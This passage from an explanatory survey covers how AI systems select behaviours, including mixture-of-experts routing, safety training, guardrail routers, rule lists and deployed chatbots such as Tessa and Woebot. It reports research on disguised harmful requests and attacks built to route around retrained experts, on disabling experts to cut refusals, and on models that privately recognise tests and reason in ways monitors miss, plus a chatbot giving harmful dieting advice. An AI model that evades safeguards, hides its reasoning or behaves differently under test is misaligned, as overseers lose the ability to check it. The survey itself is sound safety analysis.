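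Will Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024. Kurt works for .txt, which sells software for restricting model output, and so has an interest in the answer. According to Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Decoding*, Kurt objected that the restricted and unrestricted tests weren't comparable. A fair test has to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of *constrained decoding*, which is blocking tokens to enforce the format.

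*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and of blocking tokens separately. It tested six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic problems using four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it without token blocking.

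Accuracy seems to drop because the required format cuts the models' reasoning short. Models wrote less in 71% of cases when they had to use a format, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. When the models first answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format, accuracy improved clearly in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened in two. Letting them reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

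Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost no accuracy on average when the researchers only asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89% to about 30% when software forced it to use XML, an older data format. It filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of solving it. The previous version scored 87% with the same set-up. A company that updates its model therefore needs to repeat its tests, even if the list and the format stay the same.

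#### Why blocking tokens can help, and whom

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking tokens can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is permitted. Suppose the model would write the correct answer with probability *P*. At each token of that answer, some share of the model's probability lies on permitted tokens. Multiplying these shares gives *Z*, which is at most 1. Blocking the other tokens makes the probability of the correct answer *P*/*Z*, which is at least *P*.

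Their experiments on eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters are consistent with this. In one comparison on the letter-joining task, the restriction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%. The gains were largest when the rules excluded impossible answers as well as badly formatted ones.

For a system that acts, though, higher accuracy isn't always safer. Imagine that the shop's model would choose the right mode 50% of the time, wrongly cancel the order 10% of the time, and write something that isn't on the list the other 40%. If the software restricts it to the two listed modes, chosen in the same proportions, it's right 83% of the time but wrongly cancels 17% of orders. Without the restriction, the shop could have passed the unlisted 40% to a member of staff. An accuracy score counts an unusable reply and a wrong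 cancellation as equally bad, although the cancellation is worse for customers. The shop's hand-over reply prevents these extra cancellations only if the model is good at recognising when to use it.

The practical solution is to let the model reason freely and restrict only its final choice, as CRANE does. This can still go wrong if the software starts restricting the output too early. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes models that produced the marker that triggers the restriction in the middle of their reasoning. The paper's solution was to apply the restriction only when the model tried to end its reply. The restricted answer then added only 5 to 20 tokens.

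### Choosing from longer lists

A longer library can handle more requests but gives the model more ways to choose wrongly. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured how often a model picked the right tool as the list grew. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) measured accuracy on requests that need tools while adding irrelevant tools to the list.

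| Test | Tools in the shorter list | Accuracy | Tools in the longer list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, picking the right tool | 15 | 92.4% | 640 | 78.2% |
| Requests needing tools, Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 67.7% | 120 | 50.8% |
| Requests needing tools, Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 44.6% | 240 | 34.5% |

The rows measure different things, so only changes within a row are meaningful. Both Qwen models are small, and stronger ones may do better. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), the larger Qwen3.8-27B completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but none with 2,000, because the tool descriptions no longer fitted in its context.

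The contents of the list can matter as much as its length. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites research in which adding tools with similar meanings reduced accuracy. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that increasing a scientific library from 100 to 500 tools didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. It gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators with only slightly different assumptions. This is a problem for the idea of covering every situation with many closely spaced modes, because neighbouring modes are the easiest to confuse. Confusing two nearly identical drone manoeuvres may do little harm, but "cancel the order" and "cancel the delivery slot" have very different effects even though they sound alike.

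The usual remedy is to show the model only a shortlist of tools. In the tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a shortlist of about seven tools raised accuracy on the 240-tool library from 34.5% to 53.8%. But producing a good shortlist gets harder as the library grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared several search methods on libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools, and every method did worse at each larger size.

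If the shortlist omits the right tool, the model can't choose it. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the shortlists contained 65% of the tools needed when the library had 200 tools, and 44% when it had 2,000. With the largest library, the agent completed four of ten tasks and took nearly four minutes on average, much of it spent trying to recover from missing tools. The researchers then limited these recovery attempts and let the model write code that could call any tool in the library. It completed nine of the ten tasks in about 16 seconds each. Because the model can now bypass the shortlist whenever the shortlist fails, any safety argument has to cover all 2,000 tools.

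## Studies of how learned routers and rule lists select behaviour

In all those experiments a language model chose the behaviour, and nobody could prove in advance what it would choose. Many language models contain smaller selectors, whose choices researchers can observe. If these selectors sent each kind of request to a recognisable module, people might be able to check the modules one by one. The alternative is to replace the learned selector with rules that a person can read.

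### Experts inside a language model

In each layer of a *mixture-of-experts* language model, a router picks a few of several alternative sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. An ordinary language model uses the whole of every layer for every token. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore store many more parameters without doing more calculation per token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 among the models built this way.

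Mixtral 8x7B, an older model whose parameters anyone can download, has 32 layers with eight experts each. At every layer, a list of 4,096 numbers represents each token. The router multiplies this list by a matrix to give each expert a score, keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The two chosen experts process the list, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

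A model that uses two of eight experts in each layer has 28 possible pairs per layer. Over 32 layers, one token can take 28^32 routes, or about 2 × 10^46, and a reply of 100 tokens can take about 10^4,631. OLMoE, a smaller model with 16 layers, uses eight of 64 experts in each layer, which gives 4.4 billion combinations per layer and about 10^154 routes per token.

Checking Mixtral's 256 experts separately wouldn't help either. Each contains about 176 million learned numbers, about 13,000 times as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks. An expert's output is a list of 4,096 numbers for the next layer to process. Nobody knows how to write a specification for that, so such an expert is not a behaviour mode. Even a complete record of the route wouldn't determine the reply, because the same experts produce different outputs for different inputs.

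Mixtral's developers also found that its router chose experts more by grammar than by topic. Despite their name, the experts mostly don't specialise by subject, so there is no chemistry expert that a company could inspect or delete as a precaution.

### Whether harmful requests take a different route

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded which experts Mixtral used for ten harmless prompts and ten harmful ones. Mixtral used 216 of its 256 experts at similar rates for both groups, 22 noticeably more for the harmless prompts, and 18 noticeably more for the harmful ones. A second measure, based on how sensitive the model's predictions were to each expert's part of the router, classed 245 experts as shared. Siddiky chose the cut-offs by inspecting the results, so the exact counts mean little, but neither measure showed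 a separate set of experts for harmful requests.

Siddiky then blocked the five experts most strongly associated with harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. When Siddiky used the second measure to choose the five experts, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The unmodified model's count differed by ten between the two runs, as much as the first drop. The second result is more convincing because the model stopped refusing 15 prompts and started refusing only three, a split that would rarely happen by chance. But Siddiky didn't compare this with blocking five experts at random, which might also have reduced refusals.

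So refusals may depend partly on the route. This is a problem when developers train a model to be safer, because the training can change the route while leaving the experts mostly unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested for this in OLMoE. They trained the whole model to refuse disguised harmful requests, which it learned to do almost perfectly. They then made it process the same requests along the original model's routes. Only 54% to 61% of its responses were harmless, depending on the type of disguise.

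Their own method, RASA, trains the experts and the router separately:

1. Find pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, where the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one.
2. Identify the experts that the disguised versions use more often.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to send the disguised version along much the same route as the plain one.
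5. Repeat with new pairs.

| OLMoE | Original model | Ordinary safety training | RASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, model's own routes | 10–47% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, original routes restored | – | 54–61% | 94–96% |
| Success of an attack designed to avoid the retrained experts | 85% | 60% | 12% |

Further tests suggest that RASA changed the right experts. When the researchers returned only the retrained experts to their original state, the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts left the share at 92%.

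The repair is narrower than it appears from the table, though. After RASA trained the larger model, Qwen3-30B, on one type of disguise, 50% to 100% of the model's responses to each of the other two types were still harmful. Training on all three solved this, but the model then refused 24% of harmless questions that sounded sensitive, up from 5%. Ordinary safety training raised that share to between 50% and 97%. Attackers who adapted over several messages still succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA designed for conversations.

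A model can score 100% on a test because its experts have changed or because its router avoids the bad ones. Restoring the routes distinguishes these cases, which the test score alone doesn't show. The difference matters for verification because a safety result that depends on the router no longer holds once somebody retrains it.

### Putting safety where the router has no choice

Several recent models, including the latest from DeepSeek, also have *shared experts*, which process every token whatever the router does. Meng and colleagues trained only these experts to prefer safe answers, which changed at most 0.25% of each model's learned numbers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with and its average score on five tests of general ability.

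| Model | Plain requests, before → after | Disguised requests, before → after | Ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Capability falls only slightly, but disguised requests still succeed a quarter to more than half of the time. The design guarantees that a shared expert always runs, but its output is added to the outputs of the experts that the router picked, and nothing ensures that it outweighs them. A Simplex switch, by contrast, can take control away from the component it guards.

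### A router in front of safety classifiers

Routers outside a model are easier to study because each of their modules has a stated purpose. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, which labels conversations as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. Its experts are five small language models covering agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, social risks and non-violent misconduct. The router reads the conversation and sends it to any number of these experts. If it selects none, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe without any expert examining it.

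The researchers assembled 32,460 conversations from nine existing data sets, with people settling the labels that three AI models disagreed on. They trained RouteGuard on part of seven sets and kept the other two to test it on unfamiliar material. It mislabelled 10.8% of conversations as safe or unsafe on familiar material and 12.9% on unfamiliar material.

The second figure looks reassuring only because most of the unfamiliar conversations were safe. The *F1 score* is a better measure for a safety filter because it ignores the safe conversations that the filter correctly leaves alone. RouteGuard's F1 score fell from 91.5 on familiar conversations to 66.3 on unfamiliar ones. Its mistakes (missed harms or false alarms) rose from about one for every five harmful conversations it caught to about one for each harmful conversation it caught.

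Mo and colleagues don't report the router's errors separately, but they tested the same five experts with other routers. Four older types of router, including one that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, gave error rates of 20% to 29%. Changing only the router could therefore more than double the errors.

The best router, with 8 billion parameters, was also larger than the five experts it chose between, which had about 3 billion in total. A single 8-billion-parameter model trained to do the whole job made errors on 11.0% of the familiar conversations, almost the same as RouteGuard, but did worse on the unfamiliar ones, at 18.6%. Dividing the work made the experts small and specialised, but left most of the learned complexity in the router.

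A designer could avoid this by sending every conversation to all five experts, but their false alarms would add up. If each expert wrongly flagged 3% of safe conversations, independently of the others, together they would flag about 14%.

Modules make the system easier to extend. Developers can train an expert for a new kind of threat without changing the old ones, so tests of an old expert by itself remain valid. But they still have to retrain the router, which may then stop sending an old threat to the expert that recognises it. To limit this risk, Mo and colleagues retrained their router on a sample of conversations from every domain, old and new.

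### Experts that someone can remove

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) ties each expert to its subject much more firmly, by controlling what data the expert learns from. The researchers wanted organisations to be able to contribute to a shared language model without handing over their data. They started with a model trained on public web text and added experts for seven further data sets, including news, computer code, mathematics and posts from Reddit.

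Each data owner trains one expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one. The owner also trains that expert's row in the router's matrix, which determines how strongly the router favours the expert for each token. The row starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so the router favours the expert for text that resembles them. Developers build the full model by putting the experts side by side and stacking the rows, and they remove an expert by deleting it and its row.

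No other part of the model has learned from that owner's data, so the remaining model is the same as if the owner had never taken part. This follows from how the model was built, which makes it a much stronger result than testing could give. The result is weaker if developers take the optional step of tuning all the rows together on public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones, because the remaining rows would then keep a slight trace of the deleted expert.

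The design didn't reduce capability much in the tests. Adding the experts improved the public model's performance by an average of 41% across 31 tasks, and the combined model outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of compute.

Removing a data set does not necessarily remove the ability learned from it. Only news and creative writing were filtered out of the public web text, so a FlexOlmo model without its code expert was still trained on a lot of text about programming. A company that wanted to delete knowledge of dangerous chemistry would first have to ensure that it appeared in one expert's data and nowhere else, including the public text. Even then, the model might infer some of it from ordinary chemistry.

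Removing an expert also affects the rest of the model's behaviour, because tokens that used to go to that expert go to others, which may handle them differently. A model with seven removable experts has 128 possible versions, and testing one version doesn't cover the other 127.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a similar aim but trains a single network on all the data together. Developers label some of the data and let only a chosen part of the network learn from it, so that they can delete that part later. The chosen part tends to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled data too, which helps when developers can't find every dangerous document. But this is only an observed tendency, so developers have to test whether the deletion removed the knowledge, whereas FlexOlmo's guarantee about data needs no such test.

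### Decision trees

A *decision tree* is a selector that applies a series of simple tests and picks a mode based on the results. Suppose a drone has to stay between 1 and 3 metres above the ground and has two modes, climbing half a metre and descending half a metre. Its tree has a single test, which makes the drone climb if it is below 2 metres and descend otherwise.

Verifying this selector takes two checks, one for each answer. From any height between 1 and 2 metres, climbing takes the drone to between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. From any height between 2 and 3 metres, descending takes it to the same range. Staying between 1 and 3 metres is therefore an invariant, so the drone will remain within those heights for as long as it flies.

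Good decision trees are hard to train directly, so people often train them to copy a neural network. The best-known method is VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). The tree first learns from examples of the network's choices. It then controls the system, and the choices the network would have made in any new situations become further examples to learn from. Training gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice would lead to much worse results.

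On three small tasks, VIPER's trees performed as well as the networks they copied. One tree, with 31 nodes (questions and final choices), played a simplified version of Pong, and a solver proved that it would never lose. Another balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers proved that it was stable. The tree for the full Atari version of Pong had 769 nodes, 385 of them final choices. Few people could follow a whole tree of that size, but a program could still prove that small changes to its inputs wouldn't alter particular decisions.

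Later work has found limits to both the copying and the proofs. Marton and colleagues argued in 2025 that converting another kind of model into a tree loses information. Their method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly by trial and error, and it outperformed other ways of making trees on a set of standard control tasks.

It is hard to prove properties of a whole run, even when the decision tree is small. Schilling and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can determine, for every system controlled by a decision tree, whether it will stay safe forever, even if the system moves in the simplest ways. If the number of steps is fixed, an algorithm can determine this, but it may take exponentially long. The difficulty comes from the feedback loop between the tree and its surroundings, as it did with the drone whose two stable modes were unstable together. Schilling and colleagues could still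 verify several trees copied from neural networks, so the worst case may not be typical.

### Long lists of rules

Written policies usually become lists of rules rather than trees. The furniture shop might use these, applying the first one that fits:

1. If the customer mentions an injury, hand over to a person.
2. If the order is unpaid, refuse a refund.
3. If the item arrived damaged, give a refund.
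4. If the order is more than 30 days old, refuse a refund.
5. Otherwise, hand over to a person.

A customer with a damaged chair from 40 days ago gets a refund despite rule 4, because rule 3 comes first. Swapping the two rules would reverse that decision. To know when rule 4 applies, a reader has to remember that it only does so when none of the first three rules apply. In a bank of 200 rules, the meaning of the last one depends on the other 199. Exceptions make the list even harder to interpret, since "unless the item was custom-made" may override some earlier rules and not others.

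Redrawing a rule list as a tree can make it harder to follow. For example, a shop might have twenty rules that each approve a refund if two facts are both true, such as "the item is faulty" and "the customer has returned it", with no fact appearing in more than one rule. These rules fit on a page. The shop refuses a refund when exactly one fact in each pair is false, which can happen in 2^20 ways, or about a million. A tree can refuse only after it has found a false fact in every pair, so each of these combinations needs its own path. The equivalent tree therefore has more than a million endings.

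A program can still analyse a list that is too long for people to follow. With 200 rules, it can compare all 19,900 pairs and report any that require opposite actions in the same case. It can also find rules that never apply because earlier ones cover all their cases. But a person has to decide which of two conflicting rules the shop meant to take priority, and that gets harder as the list grows.

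### When a network supplies the facts

Rules and trees need facts, and a learned system often has to supply them. The proof for the drone relied on knowing its exact height. If a neural network estimates the height from a camera image instead, the proof still works as long as the estimate is never wrong by more than half a metre. If it can be wrong by 0.8 metres, a drone at 2.7 metres may read its height as 1.9, climb, and end up at 3.2, outside its safe range, even though the tree hasn't changed and anyone can read it.

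VIPER avoided this problem in Pong by giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. A system that had to find the ball on the screen would need a separate guarantee for the component that found it.

The shop's first rule has the same weakness. A language model has to decide whether "the shelf came down on my foot" mentions an injury, and if it misses one injury in twenty, the rule fails for one injured customer in twenty. Errors accumulate when a decision depends on several such judgements. If a path through a tree has five questions and the model answers each correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, the system follows the right path only about 90% of the time.

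Designers can reduce this by using recorded facts wherever they exist. For example, a database records whether an order is unpaid, so the rule against refunding unpaid orders doesn't depend on a model's reading of the conversation. It makes sense to base the most important prohibitions on such facts and leave the model's judgements for choices where an error does less harm.

### Looking inside a neural selector

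The selector will probably remain a neural network for choices that depend on language. The easiest way to investigate its choice is to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A selector could therefore choose a mode for reasons it never wrote down.

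*Interpretability* research tries to find those reasons in the network's internal calculations. For years, Anthropic's team mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how they work together. A complete explanation might have let people check a neural selector much as they check a rule list. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

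*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the recovery, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. This matters for any selector whose safety record comes from tests, because a selector that detects a test may behave differently during it.

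The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the numbers but doesn't directly reward truth or clarity, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Each description also covers only one internal state during one run, so reading a thousand of them is still a form of testing.

A short library makes this kind of investigation easier. The shop's engineers would only need to explain why the model picked "cancel the order" when the customer had asked about returns, rather than everything it might be computing. They could also use a monitor to check for signs of such errors and send doubtful cases to a person. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

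## The record of systems in service

Engineers put systems with fixed lists of behaviours into everyday use long before anyone had tools for reading a neural network's internal state. Experience with these systems reveals problems that proofs and benchmarks leave out, such as a supplier changing the list or a user misunderstanding it.

### Smart Reply

Google's Smart Reply suggested three short answers to an email, and the user could send one with a single tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in Inbox by Gmail, an email app that Google has since closed.

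The neural network behind it could write its own replies. But it had learned from real emails, so it might have suggested "your the best!", "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". Banning certain words wouldn't have been enough, because people can be offensive in ordinary language. The researchers therefore made the network choose from a list, which they built in four steps:

1. Software collected the most frequent sentences from anonymised emails, a few million in all.
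2. It simplified the grammar of each sentence so that small differences in wording no longer mattered.
3. It sorted the sentences by meaning, starting from about 100 meanings for which people had supplied a few examples each, and looked for further meanings in what was left over.
4. People checked the best examples of each meaning.

In the last step, the checkers decided whether each reply belonged under its meaning, such as "Thank you." under "thanks". This check didn't cover the effect a reply might have in a particular conversation. One of the starting meanings was "I love you", which is a good reply to a husband but not to a manager.

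Whether a suggestion suited the message depended on the selector, which used two networks. The first decided whether to suggest anything, and it let through about 11% of messages. It was meant to filter out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. The second looked for the most likely replies. It built them word by word, keeping a set number of the most promising beginnings and dropping any that didn't lead to a reply on the list. When it kept 128 beginnings, it found the same best reply as a comparison of the whole list 99% of the time. Searching this way largely avoids the distortion that blocking tokens one at a time can cause.

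Fixed rules determined the final selection of suggestions. No two could have the same meaning, and if the network produced only replies that meant yes, a rule replaced the third suggestion with one that meant no. When the researchers switched off the component that enforced this variety, users tapped suggestions about 7.5% less often.

The selector was far from reliable. In tests where the list included the reply a person had actually sent, the network ranked that reply in its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% for ranking replies by how common they were. This was good enough because the user made the final choice and could easily ignore a bad suggestion.

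People used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices. In a day it suggested about 12,900 different replies with 376 meanings, and users picked 4,115 of those replies. Kannan and colleagues conclude that five or ten stock answers would have been far too few. Still, a person could read all 12,900 in about 36 hours, at ten seconds each. Nobody reported how many people would have used suggestions that the network wrote freely, so the other 90% of mobile replies don't show how much capability was lost by limiting it to a list.

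*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that still picked its three suggestions from a fixed set. Gmail has since moved towards generated text. Smart Compose, introduced in 2018, suggests ways to finish a sentence, and in 2024 Google added longer suggested replies written by its Gemini models. Nobody can read every possible generated suggestion in advance, so the main safeguard is now the user, who decides whether to send the text.

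### Tessa and the list that changed

A mental-health chatbot's replies go straight to someone who may be ill, so a bad reply can do harm before anyone else sees it. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they wrote every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," she said in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, her team's study of more than 700 volunteers suggested that Tessa reduced eating disorders, at least in the short term.

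In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell provided screenshots.

By then Tessa was no longer the system that the researchers had tested. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract included this change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that NEDA had not been told about it and would not have approved it. Either way, the feature had the same effect as adding a free-text slot to the furniture shop's library, because the earlier evidence still applied to the original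 replies but did not cover the ones that the AI might write.

The scripted part may have been faulty too. In October 2022, the director of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to eat "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of crisps, which is bad advice for many people with eating disorders. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it and it wasn't in their original program. Both statements could be true if somebody added it later. Tessa's operators removed the text soon after the complaint. If the text was scripted, deleting it completely fixed that reply. Cass also had to deal with an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, a few months before Maxwell's conversation, and fixing it evidently didn't prevent others.

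Tessa may also have made selection errors. A volunteer on NEDA's helpline told KFF Health News that when she tried some of the questions callers often ask, Tessa replied with unrelated links.

NEDA could have prevented the worst of this with very simple software. A program can compare each outgoing message with a stored copy of the approved replies and block any that doesn't match. But whoever approved the list has to control that program, and Cass was running the whole service.

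### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a scripted chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* describes an early version as mainly a decision tree that suggested responses for the user to pick. Woebot told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure" self-help book than to a person.

Woebot Health closed the app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the company could not keep up with the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She gave this, rather than a failure of the script, as the reason for the closure. The company had this problem before it started work on adding generative AI, and then faced a second one because the FDA had published no guidance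 on testing products based on language models. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also attributes the closure to a wider preference for more adaptive, generative systems.

Woebot Health had early support from the FDA, which gave its product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Having a list of replies that people could check evidently didn't make authorisation affordable for the company. Reading every reply can show that none recommends a diet, but not that the treatment works.

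### A language model inside a script

Some companies now combine the two designs. Wysa, a chatbot that began as rule-based, uses generative AI inside what its makers call a deterministic framework. The script is meant to keep the conversation on course while the model makes it sound more natural. Woebot Health tested this combination before it closed its app.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a partly generative version of Woebot for two weeks. Both versions led users through the same activities. They asked how the user felt, tried to identify the problem, checked that they had understood it, and then offered an exercise such as questioning a negative thought. In the generative version, a language model wrote some of the text.

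Users had no direct contact with the model. One classifier checked messages for signs that users might harm themselves or others. If it found any, Woebot withheld the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. A second classifier sent users who had wandered off topic back to the exercise. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further software checked its output for harmful content, banned words and the wrong format.

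| | Scripted | Partly generative |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 79 | 81 |
| Problems that Woebot described correctly, according to users | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Average score for the bond with Woebot after two weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Average number of active days | 9 | 10 |

The first result is the clearest measure here of the drawbacks of a fixed list. The scripted version misunderstood nearly a third of the problems that users described, and the language model removed almost all of those errors. Yet users were about equally satisfied with both versions and felt equally close to them. The trial was too short and too small to show whether better understanding would have improved anyone's health.

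The researchers read all 2,207 replies the model had written and found none that broke the rules, but four that they hadn't wanted. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth was to a user who had said only that they felt hungover, and it said that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No rule covered cheerful remarks about drinking.

By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 2,207 clean replies rule out a failure rate above about 0.2%, at 99% confidence. A service that sent a million replies could still break its rules about 2,000 times. The uncertainty is greater than this, because the replies came from conversations with only 81 people and were not independent. The trial also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to, who would have been the hardest test of the first classifier. All the researchers, including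 those who judged the replies, worked for Woebot Health.

The helpline list serves as the trial's hand-over reply. It relies on a learned classifier to recognise when it is needed, and the developers had trained that classifier to look for clear intent or recent action. The classifier might have missed someone who only hinted at a plan.

### Generative therapists and their regulators

Other developers have let a language model run most of the conversation. The best-known example is Dartmouth College's Therabot. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental-health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among Therabot's users than among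 people on a waiting list.

That result suggests that Therabot is better than no treatment, but a scripted chatbot might also have beaten a waiting list. Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* also notes that a person monitored every interaction in the trial and stepped in if a response was harmful or not based on evidence. A company with millions of users could hardly afford that level of supervision.

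The risks are greater without such supervision. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* cites research by Moore and colleagues in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, and did worst with delusions. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that the entrepreneur Joe Braidwood shut down Yara, the AI therapy app he had launched, because he had decided it was too dangerous.

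US regulators have not settled what they want from these products. In November 2025, the FDA asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot built on a language model. According to the FDA's summary, the committee considered the case of a patient with major depression who had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try software. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) says the committee made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and links with ordinary care.

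Little public action followed. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from a company that sells a mental-health app, found no new FDA guidance by the end of September 2026. None of the 1,614 entries then on the agency's list of authorised AI devices was a generative product for a mental-health condition. The FDA has authorised narrower software that does not hold conversations, including, in July 2026, a prescription treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

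In 2025, Illinois and Nevada banned the use of AI to treat mental health, but developers and campaigners told Fortune (2025) that a patchwork of state laws would not be enough to protect users.

### Autopilots and mode confusion

Unlike Tessa's users, who never had to know which part of the program was answering them, pilots have to know what their autopilot is doing. An airliner's automatic controls have a small number of modes, such as climbing at a set rate or holding an altitude, and manufacturers document each one. Pilots select some modes, and the system changes to others by itself. *Mode confusion* occurs when the pilot believes one mode is active but the aircraft is in another.

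Mode confusion contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in its investigation report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine levers back to idle. The *autothrottle* normally adjusts engine power to keep the right speed, but this put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

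None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, so the speed alone would have looked reassuring. But the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

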